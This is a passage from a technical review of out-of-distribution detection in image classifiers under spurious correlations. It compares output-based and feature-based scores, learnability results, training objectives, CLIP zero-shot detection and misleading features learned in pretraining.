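Two related methods take their outliers from inside the ordinary training images. A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each region of an image before averaging them, so the classifier can also be applied to each region separately. *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (Pei, 2023) treats a region as unknown if the classifier gives the correct class a probability below 5%, and as known if the probability is over 95%. A second output of the network learns to tell the two apart and serves as the detector. With ImageNet as the known data and iNaturalist as the unknown, its FPR95 was 14.8%, compared with 55.0% for the softmax score.

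Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, select background regions in much the same way, but fine-tune an ERM classifier to make their feature vectors shorter:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \max\left(\lVert h_j \rVert_2 - \mu,\; 0\right)$$

Here L_CE is the usual classification loss, S is the set of selected regions, h_j is the feature vector of region j, and μ is the length below which the penalty stops. Shorter vectors generally produce smaller logits, so a scene made up of such regions should get a lower energy score. With the energy score, FPR95 fell from 69.4% to 35.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.9% to 33.4% on ImageNet-100.

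Ye and colleagues point out that their method does best on two collections of natural scenes, SUN and Places, whose backgrounds resemble those in ImageNet-100. Their final detector also clips unusually large activations, a technique called ReAct, so the fair comparison is with ReAct alone:

| OOD inputs | ReAct alone, FPR95 | With background fine-tuning, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 47.6% | 25.9% |
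| Places (scenes) | 47.2% | 36.8% |
| Textures | 50.9% | 30.0% |
| iNaturalist | 30.6% | 34.6% |

Textures have no such scenery, but FPR95 fell about as much for them as for SUN, and twice as much as for Places. Shared backgrounds therefore don't explain the pattern very well.

Neither Pei nor Ye and colleagues tested a controlled spurious correlation, and their way of finding background regions might fail under one. Both methods treat a region as background if the classifier gives the correct class a low probability there. A classifier that has learned to use water gives "waterbird" a high probability for a patch of lake behind the bird, so the fine-tuning would leave that patch alone, and Pei's method could even label it as known. ASCOOD has a milder version of this problem because its gradients highlight whatever pixels the classifier uses, although in Regmi's examples from late in training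 those pixels were on the birds.

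## Would detection work if there were no spurious correlation?

Detection would often still fail. Removing the correlation from Waterbirds left an FPR95 of about 60%, and Li and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve a misleading background: training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart. Every training image in Waterbirds shows a bird, so a network can reach zero loss without learning that both kinds of bird have feathers, even though feathers would distinguish them from a boat or an empty lake.

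### What output-based scores measure

An output-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Li and colleagues argue that this differs from how likely the input is to belong to no known class, and that the difference causes detectors to reject some inputs from known classes and accept some from unknown ones.

Known images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs, and found that output-based scores distinguished them from unknown objects with an AUROC of only about 60%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found a similar weakness on ImageNet. The softmax score separated unknown images from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known ones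 with an AUROC of only 67.7%. The Gram score, which uses internal features, reached 89.7% in both cases, so a detector can avoid this confusion.

Models can also label unknown images confidently. When Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, its confidence was nearly the same on dogs as on trucks. Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unknown images, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

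Their evidence from language is less convincing. They used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and its output-based scores wrongly accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, as in-distribution. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so a model that accepts these pairs is arguably generalising as it should.

### What feature-based scores miss

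Feature-based scores fail if the network gives known and unknown inputs the same features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. To tell cats from airplanes and trucks, the network only needs to recognise general animal features, which dogs share. Dogs are an especially hard unknown class here, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

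To measure the problem on a larger scale, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet networks, using labelled examples of both known and unknown images. No real detector would have this information, yet the "oracle" could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. The hardest was ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle is linear and a detector with a curved boundary might do better on the same features.

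Detection can also fail when the features do contain the necessary information. Most directions in feature space don't help distinguish unknown objects from known ones, but a distance combines them all. Suppose the features of known images vary normally with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and unknown images differ only by a shift of 4 in one direction. Measuring distance in that direction alone would give an AUROC of 99.5%. With 32 directions the AUROC falls to about 88%, and with 512, the number in a ResNet-18, it falls to about 64%. The shift is the same size in each case, but random variation in the other directions makes it harder to detect.

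Li and colleagues tested this by computing the principal components, or directions of greatest variation, of the known and unknown features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the best detection. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers among the four networks, the increase closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

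A designer could not do the same in practice, because choosing the directions required examples of the unknown images. The choice also didn't transfer, since the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs.

### Outliers, density models and scale

The obvious remedy is to show the network some unknown images. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

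$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), y_u)$$

Here D_out is a collection of outliers, y_u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the new term. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way. Detection improved for most kinds of unknown object, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy on known classes in changed conditions also fell by more than 10%. A bird classifier trained this way might reject more boats but recognise fewer waterbirds in car parks.

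Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "other" class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines and keyboards than to cups. Ensembles treat disagreement between models as a sign of novelty, but with enough data on the known classes the models come to agree, even though just as many kinds of object remain unknown.

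One could instead model the probability of known inputs directly, without a classifier. Li and colleagues show why even a perfect model of this kind may not detect unknown inputs well. Suppose known inputs follow N(0, 1) and unknown inputs follow N(2, 1). Using the true density of the known inputs as a score gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, scores smaller numbers as more familiar and gives 92%. It does better only because the unknown inputs tend to lie above the known ones. If they followed N(−2, 1), its AUROC would be 8%, while the true density would still give 86%. The best detector therefore depends on the distribution of the unknown inputs, which the designer doesn't know.

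Detection improves with larger models, but slowly. With the softmax score, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a far larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with the larger network's features, the oracle's error was over 5%. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection, but deny that it corrects the mismatch between what the network learns and what detection requires.

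### How this fits with reliance on the background

Removing a classifier's reliance on the background can help, but it may not be enough, because an unknown object may share invariant features with a known class. For example, a pedal boat shaped like a swan has a neck and a beak. The table uses the Gaussian example from earlier sections to illustrate the size of the effect, giving FPR95 for unknown objects on water at different averages of their invariant feature. For real waterbirds, that average is 3.

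| Average invariant feature of the unknown object | Classifier ignores the background | Classifier relies on it heavily (environment mean 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 44% |
| 1 | 37% | 67% |
| 2 | 74% | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% |

For objects that look little like a waterbird, ignoring the background reduces FPR95 by 26 to 30 points. The reduction falls to 11 points at an average of 2 and to zero at 3. The detector would then need another feature, such as feathers, but training on class labels alone does not require the network to encode it.

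Training on Regmi's altered images improved detection on Waterbirds much more than reweighting did, perhaps because only the altered images reward the network for detecting whether a bird is present.

The two explanations also overlap. When known and unknown objects share a setting, the background is one of the irrelevant directions that add noise to a feature distance. Zhang and Ranganath's penalty, which removes background information from the features, is a limited form of the selection that Li and colleagues made with principal components. It needs no examples of unknown objects because the designer already knows that the background should not matter. But it can't identify the directions that do matter, which may include the background when an unknown object appears in an unfamiliar setting.

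*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), which studied classifiers trained on a single domain, suggests that detection is harder when both the setting and the object are similar to those in the training data. One Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 1.09% for inputs from other domains, but 81.2% for held-out classes from the same domain, averaged over eight benchmarks. Held-out classes resemble the training images in both visual style and object features, so it is unclear from these figures which similarity matters more.

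However, a network may still learn features that its training task doesn't require. The ColorMNIST classifiers of Ming and colleagues only had to tell 0 from 1, so they didn't need to learn about other digits, just as a car-and-truck classifier doesn't need to learn about dogs. Yet without a spurious correlation, they wrongly accepted only 5.4% of the other digits.

To help separate the explanations on Waterbirds, an experimenter could train ERM classifiers at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 and fit an oracle to the features of each, using bird photographs and empty scenes. If the oracle did poorly at both values, the network would lack the features that detection needs, with or without a correlation. If it did well at r = 0.5 and worse at r = 0.9, the correlation would have kept the network from learning them. If it did well at both, the features would contain the information and the detector would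 be failing to use it.

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the related "familiarity hypothesis", that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than to the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports this hypothesis with an experiment on CIFAR-10. Unknown images were easier to detect when cropped, which disrupts their overall structure, than when resized, which preserves it. If the hypothesis is right, the swan boat's pedals and seats would not lead a detector to flag it as unknown as long as the neck and beak were there. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) likewise argues that a detector relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies when the network's features do not capture what is new about them.

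### In defence of classifier-based detection

An oracle outperforms a detector partly because it has more information. It trains on labelled examples of the objects it has to find, so we would expect it to do better even if the detector made the best possible use of the known data. A large gap in performance shows how much those examples help, but the detector may still be useful without them.

Some detectors do well on held-out classes when there is no planted correlation. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) first measured an AUROC of 32.6% for detecting memos among other office documents. The score was low because the network had trained on memos and the detector's set of known examples included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After the network was retrained without memos, the AUROC was 91.1%. With each of four document types held out in turn, a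 Mahalanobis detector reached AUROCs between 86.2% and 93.7%.

Balachandran describes this as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, and much of the work supports that argument. Over 19 corrected settings, a linear classifier with labelled examples of the unknown class reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. The worst case was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the detectors scored 51% to 60% and the classifier scored 88.2%. The network evidently encoded a good deal of useful information that the detectors missed.

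### What learnability theory adds

Whether a detector can succeed at all without unknown examples is also a mathematical question. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call a detection problem learnable if some algorithm that sees only known data approaches the best detector in its family as the data grow. It has to do so for every unknown distribution that the problem allows. They prove that this requires

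$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here h is a detector that also classifies the inputs it accepts, R^in and R^out are its expected losses on known and unknown inputs, and R^α is its loss on a mixture in which a share α of the inputs are unknown. Under the condition, a single detector can come close to the lowest possible loss on known inputs and on unknown inputs at the same time.

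The condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap. If the known classes are perfectly separable, a detector that accepts everything can have zero loss on known inputs, and one that rejects everything has zero loss on unknown inputs, so the right side is zero. But if some inputs could be either known or unknown, every detector makes mistakes on the mixture, so the left side is positive. Photographs of cats and dogs do not overlap in this sense, but their features can overlap after a network has reduced them to what separates cats from trucks. Detection is then unlearnable from those features alone.

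Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is not always learnable, even when the known and unknown distributions don't overlap. If the detectors are built from fully connected networks and the non-overlapping distributions can be arbitrary, detection is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Their positive results cover narrower cases, including unknown images that clearly differ from the known ones in both class and style, and give some theoretical support for the softmax and energy scores. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work in every case.

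*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by allowing the required sample size to depend on the distribution. Detection is still not always learnable when known and unknown inputs merely do not overlap, but it is learnable when they are more than a fixed distance τ apart. The paper's algorithm accepts an input only if no unknown distribution consistent with the training data could have produced it. With a gap of τ, it accepts every input within τ of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector.

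However, the number of examples can be enormous. Covering a ball of diameter 10τ in ten dimensions takes at least 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) balls of radius τ. Real data usually occupy much less of the space than this worst case assumes.

Their main analysis ignores class labels, so it supports detection from examples of known objects rather than from a classifier as such. The theorem also assumes that the gap exists. If a network gives dogs the same features as cats, the gap is gone, and more photographs of cats won't restore it. The theory is therefore consistent with Li and colleagues' view that the features are critical, but it doesn't imply that a classifier's features must be inadequate.

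### Ordinary training on standard benchmarks

The usual benchmarks have no planted correlation, though they surely contain natural ones, such as airplanes against the sky. They show how ordinary training performs when nobody has set out to mislead it. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 with four losses:

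- **Cross-entropy** is the usual logarithmic loss.
- **Prototype loss** learns a central point for each class and turns an image's distances to these points into class probabilities.
- **Triplet loss** compares an image with one from its own class and one from another class, and penalises the network unless the first is closer by a set margin.
- **Average-precision loss** ranks images by their score for each class and penalises members of other classes that rank above true members.

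The experiments used OpenOOD, a benchmark that divides unknown images into "near" collections, which resemble the known classes, and "far" collections, which do not. The table gives AUROC averaged over five runs.

| Known classes | Unknown images | Cross-entropy | Prototype | Triplet | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.2% | 87.9% | 88.9% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.0% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
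| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.9% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 80.5% | 79.9% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.5% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 91.2% | 89.7% | 84.7% | 90.5% |

Cross-entropy is the most consistent of the four losses. It is never more than 1.4 points below the best, while the prototype and average-precision losses fall up to 2.8 points behind and the triplet loss up to 9.1. On CIFAR-10, though, the average-precision loss beats cross-entropy on far images by about four standard errors.

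Genç and colleagues paired each loss with a score that suits it, such as the distance to the nearest training image for the triplet loss and a probability-based score for cross-entropy, so the table compares pairs of losses and scores rather than losses alone. The triplet network classified only 68.1% of known ImageNet-200 images correctly, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy, so its features were probably poor in general.

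According to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the choice of detection score matters a great deal. The study tested 21 scores on eight collections of unknown images, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, including adversarial training, many kinds of data augmentation and contrastive pretraining. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2%, then showed a very weak decline among more accurate networks (rank correlation −0.08). Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, compressed the features and made known and unknown images overlap more.

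The kind of unknown image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of recipe and score explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. A recipe that helps one score can harm another, so a ranking that tests each loss with only one score, like that of Genç and colleagues, might change with different scores.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained in three ways. The first used ordinary cross-entropy with an added component that predicts the network's own confidence, the second mixed the correct label into the network's predictions during training, and the third gave the network an option to abstain. A convolutional network showed the same broad pattern under all three. Scores based on the logits, such as the energy score, did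 best on unknown images close to the known classes, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the images grew more distant. A vision transformer showed a different pattern.

They also found that which scores worked best depended on how tightly the features of each class clustered. From measurements of this clustering alone, they could shortlist scores for a new convolutional network without any unknown images. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single score used everywhere. However, they ranked the scores within each way of training, so their results do not show which way of training gives the best detection.

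None of these three studies tests whether averaging the loss is a mistake. Cross-entropy is one choice of the loss ℓ in the ERM formula, and replacing it with the prototype loss still leaves an average over training images. The triplet loss averages over sets of three images. The average-precision loss depends on a ranking of many images, so it isn't a simple average, but like the others it ignores the environment. GDRO drops the average, IRM adds a penalty to it, and both can still use cross-entropy. Cross-entropy's good results on OpenOOD are therefore a reason to prefer it to the other three losses, but little evidence about whether ERM detects better than IRM or GDRO.

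## Do large pretrained models avoid the problem?

Pretraining avoids part of the problem. A network pretrained on broad data can separate birds from empty lakes almost perfectly before any training on the correlated task. But a classifier fitted to its features on correlated data may still accept many empty lakes, and training the network further on such data tends to make detection worse. Large pretrained models also have their own misleading features.

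The argument for pretraining is that broader data makes the background less predictive of the label. A network trained only on Waterbirds has two labels to predict, and water is strong evidence for one of them. In ImageNet, ducks, canoes and lighthouses have separate labels but all appear near water, so the network has to learn what a duck looks like. Captions can provide more information than labels, because they may mention the lake as well as the bird. Pretraining usually minimises an average loss too, so any benefit would come from the data rather than from a different objective.

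### Zero-shot detection with CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph without further training ("zero-shot"), a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose phrase is closest to the photograph. A method called maximum concept matching turns these comparisons into a detection score:

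$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(h(x),\, t_k)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(h(x),\, t_j)/T}}$$

Here h(x) is the image vector, t_k is the text vector for class k, cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and T is a temperature. Suppose T is 0.01, and a photograph of a gull has a similarity of 0.30 to "waterbird" and 0.24 to "landbird". The photograph's score is 0.998. A photograph of an empty lake with similarities of 0.22 and 0.21 scores 0.73, so a threshold between the two scores would reject it.

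Zohrabi and colleagues compare published results for spurious inputs on Waterbirds, and list an AUROC of 98.4% and an FPR95 of 5.9% for this method. Two later papers reran it and got worse results. One reported an AUROC of 93.3% and an FPR95 of 14.5%, and the other reported 90.3% and 25.7%. Different phrases or generated versions of Waterbirds might explain the gap. Even the worst of these results is far better than that of Ming and colleagues' ERM classifiers, whose AUROC at r = 0.9 was 79.8%.

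The two later papers also tried to improve the method. One added the names of many things unlike the known classes and lowered the score of images that matched them, which raised AUROC from 93.3% to 94.7%. The other averaged the model's confidence over copies of each image corrupted by, for example, fog or blur. This left AUROC almost unchanged, at 90.5%, and worsened FPR95 from 25.7% to 33.2%.

However, as Zohrabi and colleagues point out, this is an incomplete test of spurious correlation. The correlation strength r describes the Waterbirds training set, which a zero-shot detector never uses, so its AUROC on the same test images would be identical whether r was 0.5 or 0.9. Whatever CLIP learned about birds and water from its pretraining data, it doesn't usually mistake an empty lake for a bird, but we can't infer from this that it would resist a correlation in data used to train it for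 the task.

Boats and lakes are "unknown" here only in the sense that the user left them off the list of classes. CLIP's training data almost certainly included many pictures of both. A zero-shot detector might do much worse on objects that rarely appear in captioned photographs.

### Fitting a detector to fixed features

A more relevant test keeps the pretrained network fixed but fits the detector to images in which bird type and background are correlated. SPROD, which represents each class by several averages, reached an AUROC of 99.0% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on Waterbirds with CLIP's image features and no text. CLIP's features therefore contain enough information to reject empty scenes, even when the detector is fitted to correlated images.

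An output-based score can still fail when the features are good. Zohrabi and colleagues repeated their main comparison on ten pretrained networks without training them further. The table gives the AUROC on spurious inputs for some of these networks. DINOv2-S is a small network trained on unlabelled images.

| Fixed network | Waterbirds, softmax | Waterbirds, nearest neighbours | CelebA, softmax | CelebA, SPROD |
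|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.1% | 93.9% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 65.5% | 98.9% | 44.9% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B | 75.6% | 90.0% | 43.4% | 54.8% |
| DINOv2-S | 80.1% | 99.3% | 34.0% | 63.4% |
| Swin-B | 82.8% | 90.4% | 30.9% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.1% | 96.7% | 30.4% | 64.0% |

On Waterbirds, the nearest-neighbour score does better than softmax with every network. ConvNeXt-B has the best softmax result of the ten networks, but its FPR95 is 59.0%. Because the features were learned before any training on the correlated data, this weakness must come from the classifier on top or from the score itself.

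The CelebA results are poor with every network, and the three networks with the best softmax scores on Waterbirds have the worst on CelebA. A likely reason is that, as noted earlier, a bald man could reasonably count as "not blond". A better network may assign him that label with higher confidence.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, split CLIP's image vectors into 30,000 components, most of them inactive for any given image, and estimated how much each active one contributed to the match between an image and a phrase. They found hundreds of components that influenced the match for unexpected reasons, such as words with two meanings, writing visible in the picture, or quirks of the dataset. Even so, classifying images by comparing them with text was more robust to spurious correlations than using a linear classifier trained on the same image vectors. In a test on skin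 lesions, a linear classifier relied on background features, and correcting this improved its robustness. The study did not test whether the classifiers could reject unknown classes, but it also suggests that much of the risk comes from fitting a classifier to correlated data.

### Training the network further

Training the network itself on the correlated data can also change its features. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the experiment described earlier, detection generally got worse, especially with feature-based scores.

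This is evidence that ordinary training on a small dataset can damage features that were already good for detection. The only two labels are waterbird and landbird, so nothing in the loss preserves features that distinguish birds from boats or lakes. The same training can still make the features better at separating these two classes, since it raised worst-group accuracy by almost five points in the earlier experiments on refitting the last layer.

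It doesn't follow that the correlation caused the damage. To isolate its contribution, one would subtract the damage at r = 0.5 from the damage at r = 0.9:

$$D = \left(A^{\text{fixed}}_{0.9} - A^{\text{trained}}_{0.9}\right) - \left(A^{\text{fixed}}_{0.5} - A^{\text{trained}}_{0.5}\right)$$

A is the AUROC of one score. Suppose further training lowered A from 98% to 90% at r = 0.5, and from 97% to 88% at r = 0.9. D, the difference between these two drops, would be 1 point, so the other 8 points lost at r = 0.9 would be unrelated to the correlation.

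Zohrabi and colleagues describe the two effects separately and don't report this difference. They find that a stronger correlation mainly hurts output-based scores, whereas further training mainly hurts feature-based ones. If the features had deteriorated mostly because the network learned the correlation, a stronger correlation should have hurt feature-based scores more than it did. The pattern better fits Li and colleagues' explanation that a network trained on a narrow task loses information the task doesn't require.

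Two further controls would help explain the decline in detection. The first would train the same networks on the same images with another objective, such as reweighting or GDRO. If detection declined just as much, the decline would not be specific to ERM. The second would replace the two labels with the birds' species. The network would then have to keep more information about the birds, so a smaller decline would suggest that the narrow task was the cause. Until someone runs these controls, the cautious choice for a small correlated dataset is probably to leave the pretrained network fixed and use a distance-based score.

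### Misleading features from pretraining

Broad training data also contain correlations. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They used CLIP to classify the images, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as options. For one common version of CLIP, accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

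Accuracy may fall on the edited images because the background misleads the model or because the editing makes some objects harder to recognise. To identify errors caused by the background, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar parts of each image, hid one group at a time from the network, and measured how much the match with the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the parts that mattered most lay in the background. Such errors made up 15.6% of the mistakes on the edited images, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The model got 47.8% of the edited images wrong, so background-driven errors occurred on about 7% of them. Confusions between similar things, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, were much more common.

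When the object was small, background-driven errors became more frequent, accounting for 28% to 51% of all mistakes across the 18 models tested. Increasing model size did not solve the problem, as one of the largest models had a share of 32.7%, slightly more than the 30.5% of a much smaller one. Dividing the image into finer patches helped more. With the same training data, halving the patch width reduced the share from 50.7% to 30.5%. These are all classification results, but a distant boat that fills little of the picture could cause similar errors in a detector.

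Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested models that answer questions about images. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o's suggestions and then human reviewers to find the errors that a misleading feature could explain. For example, a model says that a person carrying ski poles is skiing when the person is walking. For each remaining question, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

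This left 124 patterns, each with one original image and ten generated ones that contain the misleading feature. On the original images, the best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the questions correctly, slightly below the 40.7% expected from guessing, though with only 124 questions the difference could easily be chance. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions, so the low scores do not reflect a general inability to understand images.

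The selection makes the original images unusually hard, especially for GPT-4o, and almost guaranteed its low score of 15.3%. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test, and the best score on them was 51.5%. The newest models tested, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

Prompting and further training corrected some of these errors. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the generated images raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on patterns it had not been trained on. But its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts are often useful. The benchmark measures question answering, so a model that improves on it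 might still fail to reject an unknown object.

Some misleading features are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated why image networks can recognise how a photograph was taken and processed. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier identified an image's JPEG compression setting, out of six, 37.3% of the time (chance is 16.7%) and the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, 23.8% of the time.

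They attribute this to a correlation between such traces and what the photograph shows. Football photographs, for instance, tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of the class's images compressed with that setting. As the correlation between class and setting grew, compression interfered more with recognition, and accuracy on the original test images eventually fell. The networks also became better at identifying the camera manufacturer, although the experiment had tied only compression to the classes.

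Stojnić and colleagues found the same effect in networks trained on captioned photographs. They selected three sets of 6.4 million photographs in which camera settings were weakly, moderately or strongly associated with the topic (0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1). Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most affected by camera type and the least accurate at recognising objects. For the original ResNet-50, the researchers blurred and recoloured the training images and added a layer that hides the compression setting. These changes cut the effect of compression on recognition from 2.7 points to 0.3, but accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%.

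This study measured classification and image retrieval. Its "out-of-distribution" tests use sketches, artistic versions and corrupted photographs of known classes, so they measure generalisation rather than the rejection of unknown classes. But its findings may matter for detection benchmarks that use Waterbirds, where the known images are composites that a script has cut, pasted and saved, while the empty scenes come straight from a photograph collection. A distance-based score might separate the two partly by traces of this processing, which would make detection look better than it is. A simple first check would be to save all the test images again with the same compression settings and repeat the measurement.
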